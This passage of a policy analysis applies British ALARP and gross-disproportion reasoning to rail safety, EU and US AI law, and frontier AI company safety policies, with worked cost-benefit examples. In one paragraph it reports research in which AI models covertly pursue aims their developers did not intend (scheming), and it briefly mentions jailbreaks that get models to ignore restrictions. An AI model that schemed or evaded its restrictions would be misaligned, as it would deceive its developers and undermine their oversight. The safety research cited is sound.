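A dangerous job can also be divided among many people. Suppose a task gives one worker a 1 in 500 chance of dying each year, which is in the unacceptable region. If ten workers share it equally, each faces a 1 in 5,000 chance, which is tolerable, but the expected number of deaths stays the same. An assessor who looks only at individual risk will record an improvement.

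A third pitfall is the "reverse ALARP" argument, in which a company uses a cost-benefit analysis to justify removing a safeguard it already has. HSE's refusal to accept this argument protects workers from gradual cuts, but it also helps safeguards accumulate over time. A company that adopts a poor safeguard to please an inspector may find it very hard to remove later.

### Automatic train protection

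Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously compares a train's speed with the safe speed and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast and the driver doesn't respond. In 1989 the inquiry into a crash at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people, recommended installing ATP across the British network. ATP would not have prevented that crash, which was caused by faulty wiring, but other trains had recently collided after passing red signals. British Rail agreed to the plan and began trials on two routes.

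In 1994 British Rail and Railtrack, the new owner of the tracks, estimated that Automatic Train Protection (ATP) would cost about £14 million for each death it prevented. The government's value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for road schemes was around £750,000. The railway used a higher figure, about £2 million, for accidents that could kill many people. The estimated cost per death prevented was therefore about 19 times the road figure and 7 times the railway figure.

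With a required factor of 2 or 3, the railway could refuse ATP on either of these two values. With a factor of 10, the choice of value would have decided whether it could refuse, but that factor is for people close to the unacceptable region, and train passengers were far from it. The government accepted the advice not to install ATP nationally.

In 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had ATP from one of the trials, but it was switched off, and an older warning device was not working. In August 1999 ministers made regulations requiring a cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), by the start of 2004. Two months later a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station, and collided head-on with an express, killing 31 people. The commuter train's operator,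 Thames Trains, had decided against ATP after a cost-benefit study.

The crash did not prove that the 1994 estimate was wrong. If a national system cost roughly £750 million, a figure of £14 million per death prevented implies about 54 deaths prevented over the system's life. Ladbroke Grove alone killed more than half that number, but a forecast of rare disasters is an average, and one bad year is weak evidence against it. Even if ATP would have saved twice as many people as British Rail expected, the ratio of cost to benefit would still have been 3.5, using the railway's own value for preventing a death.

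Few people would accept that argument in late 1999. John Uff and Lord Cullen led a new inquiry into train protection, which reported in 2001. They supported TPWS as a stopgap and recommended a full European version of ATP for the faster lines, although they knew that the cost per death prevented would far exceed the usual values.

The railway finished installing TPWS by the end of 2003, at a cost of more than £500 million. TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it doesn't supervise speed continuously and is less effective at high speeds. It was estimated to prevent about two-thirds of the deaths that ATP would. Its cost was commonly put at around £10 million per death prevented, still several times the official value. Full ATP stayed on the two trial routes, and the railway is still installing the European system line by line.

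At £10 million per death prevented, £500 million prevents about 50 deaths. If road schemes at £1 million per death were waiting for funds, the same money could have prevented 500. That is a serious objection to overriding the test. But the government had promised ATP after Clapham, and rail passengers can't protect themselves from a missed signal the way drivers can from some road dangers. The official value of a life also leaves out the public's wish to avoid disasters of this kind, and ministers may reasonably give that wish some weight. An AI regulator that let a developer refuse a safeguard on cost would face the same pressure after an accident, even if its calculations had been correct.

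### Data, challenge and prosecution

The railway had decades of records on signals and collisions, and it made its estimate available for others to dispute. The RAF had good records too, but the Nimrod safety case did not use them properly. Data helped only where somebody outside the project had a reason to look at it. QinetiQ was advising the same ministry team whose safety case it was supposed to check. In 2010 the ministry created a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, to provide the scrutiny that had been missing.

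Companies also need to challenge regulators. Peter Bishop, who assesses control systems for nuclear plants, writes in *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) that he has never seen a company push back. He has seen regulation work, when a design failed assessment because it let a less critical system alter the behaviour of a more critical one. An inspector who is right in a case like that may be wrong about a lift limit, and only the company has the knowledge and the motive to say so. The Nuclear Industry Association has proposed a guide to challenging regulators' judgements, which ONR mentions with approval in its reply to Fingleton.

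The threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to take the test seriously, but the Ministry of Defence did not face that threat. Although the 1974 Act applies to the ministry, the Crown is immune from prosecution, so the most HSE can do is issue a formal censure. Railway companies could be prosecuted. Courts fined Great Western Trains £1.5 million over Southall, and fined Thames Trains £2 million and Railtrack's successor £4 million over Ladbroke Grove.

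The same threat probably drives some of the excess spending on safety in nuclear power, where a company can be punished for doing too little but loses only money by doing too much. However, the three railway fines total £7.5 million, about 1% of the estimated cost of national ATP, so they were too small to give a company a financial reason to buy it.

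## What relative tests do AI laws and company policies already use?

Current relative tests for AI compare its risks with at least four things: what engineers can achieve, what a reasonable company would do, what other AI models already make possible, and what a model is worth to the world. Frontier AI laws do not require gross disproportion, and they mostly leave the comparison to the company that builds the system.

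### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps the police. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of these systems. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the article required them to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and contained no reference to cost.

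The phrase "as far as possible" came from European law on medical devices, where its meaning had already been disputed. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes the dispute. Device makers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. Its 2009 edition treated "as far as possible" as much the same as "as low as reasonably practicable", so a manufacturer could consider the cost of a safeguard if it gave safety much more weight. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations".

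A manufacturer can nearly always add one more safeguard, so a rule that ignores cost sets no point at which it can stop. The bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop, and in practice they came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that it had done enough. Some consultants advised companies that wanted to consider the economics of risk to do so in a separate document.

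Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a cost-blind rule leads companies to hide their cost-benefit analyses. Their evidence is thin, since the only advice to do this that they quote comes from a trade magazine, and a company could have innocent reasons for keeping business risks in a separate file. But the incentive they describe is real. Cost will influence where a company stops reducing risk, and if the rule forbids the company to say so, no inspector can check whether it weighed cost and safety properly. Under the British test, the company has to show the inspector how it weighed them.

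The medical rule later became less rigid. Under a 2017 regulation, a manufacturer's duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a manufacturer of electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with an electric current, doesn't have to make them safer by lowering the power until they can't cut. The Commission copied "as far as possible" into its AI proposal but left out this definition.

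The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both tried to soften the draft. The final text takes something from each:

| Version | Risks covered | How far to reduce them | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft, 2021 | Known and foreseeable | "as far as possible" | "judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Reasonably foreseeable | "as far as technically feasible" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
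| Final Act | Reasonably foreseeable, if the provider can "reasonably" mitigate them | "in as far as technically feasible" | "judged to be acceptable" |

The limit to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate came from the Council.

The phrase "technically feasible" seems to leave out cost, as did the older British duty to do whatever was "practicable". But the final text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, also calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and for "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. Legal scholars disagree about whether this lets a provider weigh cost against safety. If it does, the article does not specify how much weight to give safety.

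Read literally, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate, so it does not apply to a serious danger that no reasonable change to a system's design, and no warning to its users, would reduce. The dangerous factory with no affordable precautions left would fall outside the rule in the same way. A court might avoid this result by treating the separate requirement that the "overall residual risk" be acceptable as a ceiling. However, the article doesn't specify who judges the risk acceptable or by what standard, and for most high-risk systems the provider certifies its own compliance.

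Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. Each provider can choose its own thresholds, as long as they are appropriate to the system's purpose.

Nobody knows yet how inspectors will interpret these tests. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for the main list of high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

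### Who decides what is reasonable?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test, but they see a serious problem with it. Deciding whether a precaution is reasonable means judging how much the activity is worth and whose interests matter most. Judges have constitutional authority to weigh competing rights, yet critics still accuse them of passing off personal preferences as the view of a "reasonable person". An AI company's engineers lack that authority, and their employer saves money whenever they resolve a doubt in favour of the cheaper option.

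Someone still has to make these judgements under a cost-blind rule. If "as far as possible" in practice means the state of the art, the companies and standards bodies that define the state of the art will make them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If large developers set the state of the art, such a commercial decision could lower the legal standard for everyone.

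They would keep the weighing but change who controls it. Regulators would publish guidance on acceptable risk, people affected by a system would have a say, and the law would state clearly that safety counts for more than cost. They suggest the British standard as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and the Parliament's, because it is already weighted towards safety and risk managers know how to use it.

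The extra weight on safety would help if a company were moderately biased in its own favour, but not if it left out a harm altogether or thought that some people's rights mattered less. To address those problems, outsiders have to see the analysis and be able to object. The Parliament wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders in reducing risks "when relevant", but the final Article 9 omits this.

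### The EU's code for frontier models

Article 9 applies to systems with particular high-risk uses. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes frontier AI. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

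The code requires each developer to set its own limits. Under Commitment 4, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a developer must specify criteria for acceptable systemic risk and use them to decide whether to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, the developer must set a clear and measurable threshold for each risk, justify the thresholds, explain how they guide its decisions, and leave a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards fail.

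This is an absolute limit in form, but the EU doesn't say how high it should be. Two developers could choose very different levels of risk and both comply, as long as each can justify its choice to the regulator.

The code also contains two comparisons, one with the state of the art and one with older models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers will often need "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That is stricter than good practice in British law, which only has to be good enough. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template based on the code, with a section for "similarly safe or safer models". A developer that can show its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed may do less testing. This is reasonable if the first assessment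 was sound, but any mistake in it will carry over to the later models.

### "Unreasonable risk" in American state laws

Two American state legislatures have passed bills to ban the release of frontier models that pose an "unreasonable risk", but neither ban became law. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, included a similar ban, but the governor signed the act that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it into line with a milder Californian law, SB 53.

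SB-53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the risk itself to be reasonable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The developer's promises therefore become its legal standard, which is easier to meet if it promises little.

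Some laws on more ordinary harms do use "reasonable" as a standard of conduct. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending.

To decide whether someone acted reasonably, courts in American and English negligence cases consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, what a precaution would have cost, and how much the precaution would have reduced the activity's usefulness. They don't require the cost to be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a company could refuse a safeguard more easily than under the British gross disproportion test.

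In another respect, the vetoed Californian wording was stricter than the British test, because it applied to the decision to release the model rather than to each safeguard. A developer that had adopted every affordable safeguard could still have been in breach if the remaining risk was unreasonable. But the developer would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable, with no accident record or earlier cases to guide it.

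### Reasonable practicability in New South Wales

New South Wales has applied the reasonable practicability standard to AI, though only in the workplace. In November 2025, its government introduced legislation on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business that uses such a system to allocate work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that this does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance targets, intrusive monitoring or discrimination.

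The duty fits easily into Australian safety law, which already defines "reasonably practicable". It also deals with harms that an employer can measure. If software gives warehouse staff too little time for each task, the effect should be visible in injury records, and the employer can estimate what slower targets would cost.

This duty is a poor guide to frontier AI because it falls on the employer who uses the software rather than the developer who trained the model, and the harm is overwork or stress rather than a catastrophe. It shows that legislators can write reasonable practicability into an AI law without difficulty, but not whether a developer could carry out the weighing for a catastrophic risk.

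### How the leading companies decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build their policies around capability thresholds. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards or withholds the model.

A capability threshold is not a limit on risk, because the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the capability and how often the safeguards would stop them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the policies of twelve companies, found that none combined the severity of a harm with a probability. OpenAI's April 2025 policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but set no limit on the probability of such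 harm. xAI's August 2025 policy set numerical limits on test results, which do not convert into a probability of catastrophe. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a standard test.

Anthropic used to make something closer to an absolute commitment. Its first policy, in 2023, set out safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and promised a pause if the company could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this approach in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the old policy aimed to make the "absolute risk levels" of its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now thinks this could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others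 carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, although it expects to meet them for some thresholds.

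Anthropic also publishes risk reports that explain whether it believes the risks of training or releasing its models are justified by their benefits to the world. The British test applies to one safeguard at a time, but Anthropic weighs all the remaining risk against all the benefit, which is closer to the principle of justification in radiation protection. This could fill a gap in the British test, because it allows the conclusion that a model should not exist. But governments usually decide whether a use of radiation is justified, whereas here the company that would profit decides. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review the reports.

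Other clauses in company policies concern marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen starting point. Under the previous version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised then to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. OpenAI's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Google DeepMind added one in September 2025, formally allowing a model's small increase in risk relative to competitors to count in favour of releasing it.

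### How total risk can rise unnoticed

Marginal risk is the right measure of what a developer's own decision will change. If terrorists can already get the same help from another model, withholding this one protects nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the related point that a fixed threshold puts a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards.

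Relative tests can let risk build up when everyone applies them repeatedly. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available. After 25 releases, the total risk could be more than ten times what it was at the start, even though every release passed the test, no single decision looked reckless, and no company was responsible for more than a small part of the increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same objection to comparisons with competitors, because if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for all the others falls too.

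A company can prevent some of this by fixing the baseline at a date. The policies differ a good deal here:

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons) | A model that can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (AI research) | AI progress at double the usual speed | The fastest sustained progress without much help from AI |
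| OpenAI, April 2025 (AI research) | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 (AI research) | A substantial acceleration, such as a doubling | The pace in 2020–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (AI research) | A substantial acceleration | "historical rates" |
| Meta, July 2025 (all risks) | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Whatever else is available |

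Because Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline, a model can cross the threshold for novel weapons even if the previous year's models were nearly as dangerous. Google DeepMind, by contrast, replaced "2020–2024" with "historical rates". If AI speeds up research every year, the historical rate also rises, and the same acceleration looks smaller by comparison. Meta's wording was the weakest, because either of two equally dangerous models could be used to justify the other.

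A fixed baseline only ensures that the threshold still detects dangerous models. Once a model has crossed it, the company still has to decide how much risk to accept, and may compare itself with competitors at that point. A company could also state the total risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the main aim of Anthropic's risk reports as candour about the total, including when a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from other models. Readers could then see the total rising, although the comparison itself would not stop the increase.

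The gross disproportion test has the same weakness, because it counts only the risk that a measure removes. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and a safeguard would cost each of them £10 million a year. If all ten adopted it, expected harm would fall by £500 million a year, five times the total cost. If only one adopts it, anyone planning an attack can switch to one of the other nine models. Harm then hardly falls, so each of the ten can argue that the cost of adopting the safeguard alone is grossly disproportionate.

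A regulator could avoid this by weighing the safeguard for the whole industry at once, much as Asquith wanted to weigh all the Coal Board's roads together. The law would then require the safeguard of all ten, and none could use the others as an excuse. This works only within the regulator's jurisdiction. If an eleventh model is available from abroad, or anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, developers could again argue that their own models add little marginal risk.

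### The French rail rule

French rail law also compares new systems with existing ones, but in a way that pushes risk down. Under the GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"), a new railway or metro system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. Designers can therefore offset a added risk in one part of the system with a safety gain in another. A driverless metro has nobody in the cab to help passengers in an emergency, but it can pass if platform doors and automatic braking prevent more harm than a driver would have.

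The rule sets a numerical limit indirectly, because the accident rate of the existing system becomes the limit for the new one. It doesn't require anyone to put a value on a life, choose a disproportion factor or calculate an ideal level of risk. Unlike the British test, it doesn't by itself require a cheap improvement once the new system is as safe as the old one.

A rule of this kind for AI would forbid a developer from releasing a model that was more dangerous overall than the one before it. More capable models tend to be more dangerous if nothing else changes, so safeguards would have to improve at least as fast as capabilities. This is much stricter than the competitor clauses, because a French designer has to match a system that the authorities have already accepted as safe. A developer that relies on marginal risk may compare its model with the most careless one on the market.

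The rail rule depends on three things that frontier AI lacks. Railways have long accident records, so an engineer can say how safe the old system was. The public has lived with that level of risk for years and broadly accepted it, whereas nobody decided that the risk from today's AI models was acceptable. A new train also usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model often adds to those already in use, so total risk can rise even if each model is as safe as the last. Total risk can also rise as more people use AI, just as it would on a railway that carried more passengers.

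### Are company policies good practice yet?

A British inspector would normally start with relevant good practice, and for the most part these policies would not qualify. Good practice consists of specific measures, such as a second shut-off valve, but a company's safety policy mostly describes how the company will make decisions, and much of it is optional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

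The twelve policies in the same study scored low against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with a range of 8% to 34% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are for published documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The criteria also reward policies that resemble those of older industries, and some of those policies may not suit AI. Even so, a company with the median score could triple it by borrowing from its competitors, which means the industry has not settled on a common minimum.

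Experts have not settled on one either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and says that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. Researchers still dispute how effective such practices are, so HSE could hardly assume that anyone had properly weighed their costs and benefits.

Individual safeguards are better suited to serve as a minimum standard. To stop people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and continuous monitoring of threats. A regulator could require at least similar safeguards for every model with the same capability. A developer that wanted to do less would have to show that its alternative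 was as safe, and could not justify it on cost alone.

The European code is the most likely source of such a minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations around the world. In ONR's ranking of good practice, a code approved by a regulator would carry far more weight than a company's own policy. But as with the noise code in *Quantum*, companies could keep relying on the European code after it was out of date, and AI is changing much faster than factory noise did.

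American courts are less willing to let an industry set its own standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards could similarly serve as legal evidence of what a reasonable developer would do. The case also means that a frontier developer could fully follow its own policy, match all its competitors' precautions, and still be negligent if it left out a cheap safeguard.

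## Can a disproportion factor be calculated for a frontier AI safeguard?

Anyone can calculate a disproportion factor for a frontier AI safeguard, but the result depends mostly on how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. The calculation can still settle some cases, because the cost of a cheap and effective safeguard is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit under almost any published estimate. The calculation is least useful for extinction risks, where it would justify almost any expense.

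### A £1 billion safeguard

Take an invented example. A safeguard costs £1 billion and reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill one million people. With a VPF of £2 million, the loss of life comes to £2 trillion. The ratio of cost to benefit then depends on how far the chance falls:

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Value of the reduction | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | £2 million | 500 |
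| 1 in 20,000 | £100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | £1 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | £20 billion | 0.05 |

With a required factor of 10, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 20,000. With a factor of 1, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. The choice of factor therefore changes the threshold tenfold, while the estimates in the table differ ten-thousandfold, so the dispute over the risk matters much more here than the dispute over the word "grossly".

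A regulator that can't tell which estimate is right can average them, but the high estimate then largely determines the average. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the safeguard removes a risk of 1 in 100 and a 99% chance that it removes a risk of 1 in a million. The average is about 1 in 10,000, so the developer must adopt the safeguard with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 1. If the regulator gave the high estimate more than 5% of the weight, a factor of 1 would be enough to require the safeguard. If it gave the high estimate less than about 0.5%, even a factor of 10 would not be enough. The choice between the two factors changes the outcome only when the weight is between these figures, where the regulator thinks the high estimate is probably wrong but can't dismiss it.

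### Baseline risk

Calculating the ratio requires an estimate of how much the safeguard reduces risk, but not of the baseline risk. The baseline still matters because it limits how much risk a safeguard can remove, and because HSE requires a higher factor where people already face more risk.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general way to estimate AI risk. They choose scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and pick indicators such as test scores. They then ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each step. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total risk. Numerical estimates have an advantage over words like "significant" because a prediction of ten times more damage can be shown to be wrong. But Murray and colleagues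 describe the field as in its infancy, and there is little data on actual harm from AI to check the risk models against.

Some of the most detailed estimates are for biological attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Righetti of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Without AI help, the estimate is 0.15% a year. It rises to about 1% a year, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and gave a median of 0.6%.

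In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments. Most expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, so the higher figure is now the relevant one.

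These estimates agree fairly well with each other, but no one can check them against events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts biological attacks with cyberattacks, where analysts can correct a bad estimate using breach reports and counts of known software flaws. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their frequency, success rate and death toll are all matters of judgement. The paper therefore does not propose a usable numerical threshold for biological risk.

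Experts disagree much more about larger catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 study that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

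All these figures cover only the dangers that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of the risks from frontier AI, so they cannot attach probabilities to them. A calculation that adds up known scenarios in effect assigns zero probability to all others. The paper proposes that some people write detailed scenarios while others, working independently like insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how damaging each one is. This should produce a longer list of scenarios, although nobody could show that it was complete.

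The required factor also depends on the baseline risk, which is low for each individual but high for society. Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year in the scenario with AI help. For each of the world's 8 billion people, that is an annual risk of less than 2 in a million, close to the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, where the factor is 1 or 2. But a 1% annual chance of such an epidemic is 1,000 times the nuclear regulator's upper boundary for an accident that kills 100 or more people. HSE tells its major-hazard inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to insist on a measure if either justifies it. A factor of about 10 therefore seems right for this risk.

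### How much risk does a safeguard remove?

Developers can measure a safeguard's effect in a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A training method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% of cases to under 1%. This does not mean that the chance of a catastrophe fell tenfold, because the remaining cases might be the most dangerous ones, or the original cases might never have led to serious harm.

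Harm does not rise in proportion to skill either. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to AI models affects people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak after seeing the results. They thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts, so such trials can at least narrow the disagreement.

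The biosecurity survey is unusual in asking directly about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the same scenario, the estimate was 0.4% with both protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

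Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough reduction of 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the smallest that counts, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth £1.7 billion at £2 million per death. A disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending up to £17 billion a year on the whole package. But the package includes closed model weights across the industry and action by DNA suppliers, which no single AI developer controls, so a developer can't tell from these figures how much its own filter contributes.

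*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has a similar gap in its calculation for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from each, and estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion in extra damage a year. Safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what ordinary public access allows to bring this below $1 billion. The paper does not show that any existing safeguard achieves this, and its figures for how much different access restrictions help are unsourced guesses.

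The $68 billion also depends on an estimate of total cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and it leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. Almost three-quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where that help is probably greatest. The paper's only strong claim is that unrestricted public access would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year, a conclusion that holds across the whole range.

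This is a sensible way to use poor estimates, and it works for biological risk too. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. With a VPF of £2 million and a factor of 10, the industry would have to adopt a safeguard costing £1 billion a year if it removed just over 4% of the risk at the lowest estimate, or 0.02% at the highest. Even with a factor of 1 and the lowest estimate, the safeguard would still be required if it removed half the risk. In this case people can disagree 250-fold about the baseline and still agree on the decision, provided they have good evidence about the share of the risk that the safeguard removes.

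### Deaths and costs

The number of deaths at stake is also uncertain, but less so than the effect of a safeguard. Righetti estimates that an epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people if it took off, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

The estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of the simulated results, but a cost-benefit analysis needs the average, which is higher because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as is common when several uncertain quantities are multiplied together, the average is roughly four times the median. A company that used the median would then overstate the ratio of cost to benefit about fourfold.

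Developers know most about the cost, or at least its direct part. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that customers, capability research and safety research compete for the same chips. If a developer spent £20 billion a year on computing and a monitoring system used 5% of it, the system would cost £1 billion a year. Slower progress is harder to price because its cost depends on what stronger models would have been worth and to whom.

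Slower progress can also increase risk. The paper distinguishes "state risk", which builds up each month that people use a model of a given capability, from "step risk", which comes from training a stronger one. If safety research slows development, the world spends longer at each level of capability and accumulates more state risk, while the step risk of reaching the next level stays the same. An assessor would have to subtract this extra risk from the benefit of the research, just as HSE subtracts the danger to workers who move chemical drums.

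### A complete calculation for a narrow AI system

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) carries out the whole exercise for an AI system that checks welds. Three of the paper's five authors had HSE affiliations. The system classifies a weld from an X-ray image as sound or as having one of three defects. The paper compares a human inspector, the AI alone, and a hybrid in which the inspector checks any weld the AI flags for one of the two more serious defects.

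For each true state of the weld, they multiplied the probability of each answer by the cost of the decision that would follow. These are the expected costs per image:

| True state of the weld | Inspector | AI alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas pockets) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration (missing weld metal) | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

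The AI saves money on sound welds, but the inspector, who is assumed to be perfect, is cheaper when a weld is defective. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is the best choice when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

The last row shows how the method handles errors that nobody has seen. The AI was tested on 246 images and correctly classified all 60 that showed lack of penetration. The method still gives a 1 in 64 chance that the AI calls such a weld sound, because it starts by treating all four possible answers as equally likely and then updates on the 60 results. On the paper's assumptions, a failure costs nearly £100,000 on average, so this chance adds about £1,500 per weld. That is the main reason why the AI comes out worse than the inspector on this defect.

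The paper also calculates what further testing would be worth. Better information has value only if it might change the decision. For 100 images showing lack of penetration, the estimated value is up to £5,107. On the paper's account, the risk is as low as reasonably practicable once further testing would cost more than it saves. This test uses a disproportion factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but a user could easily apply a higher one.

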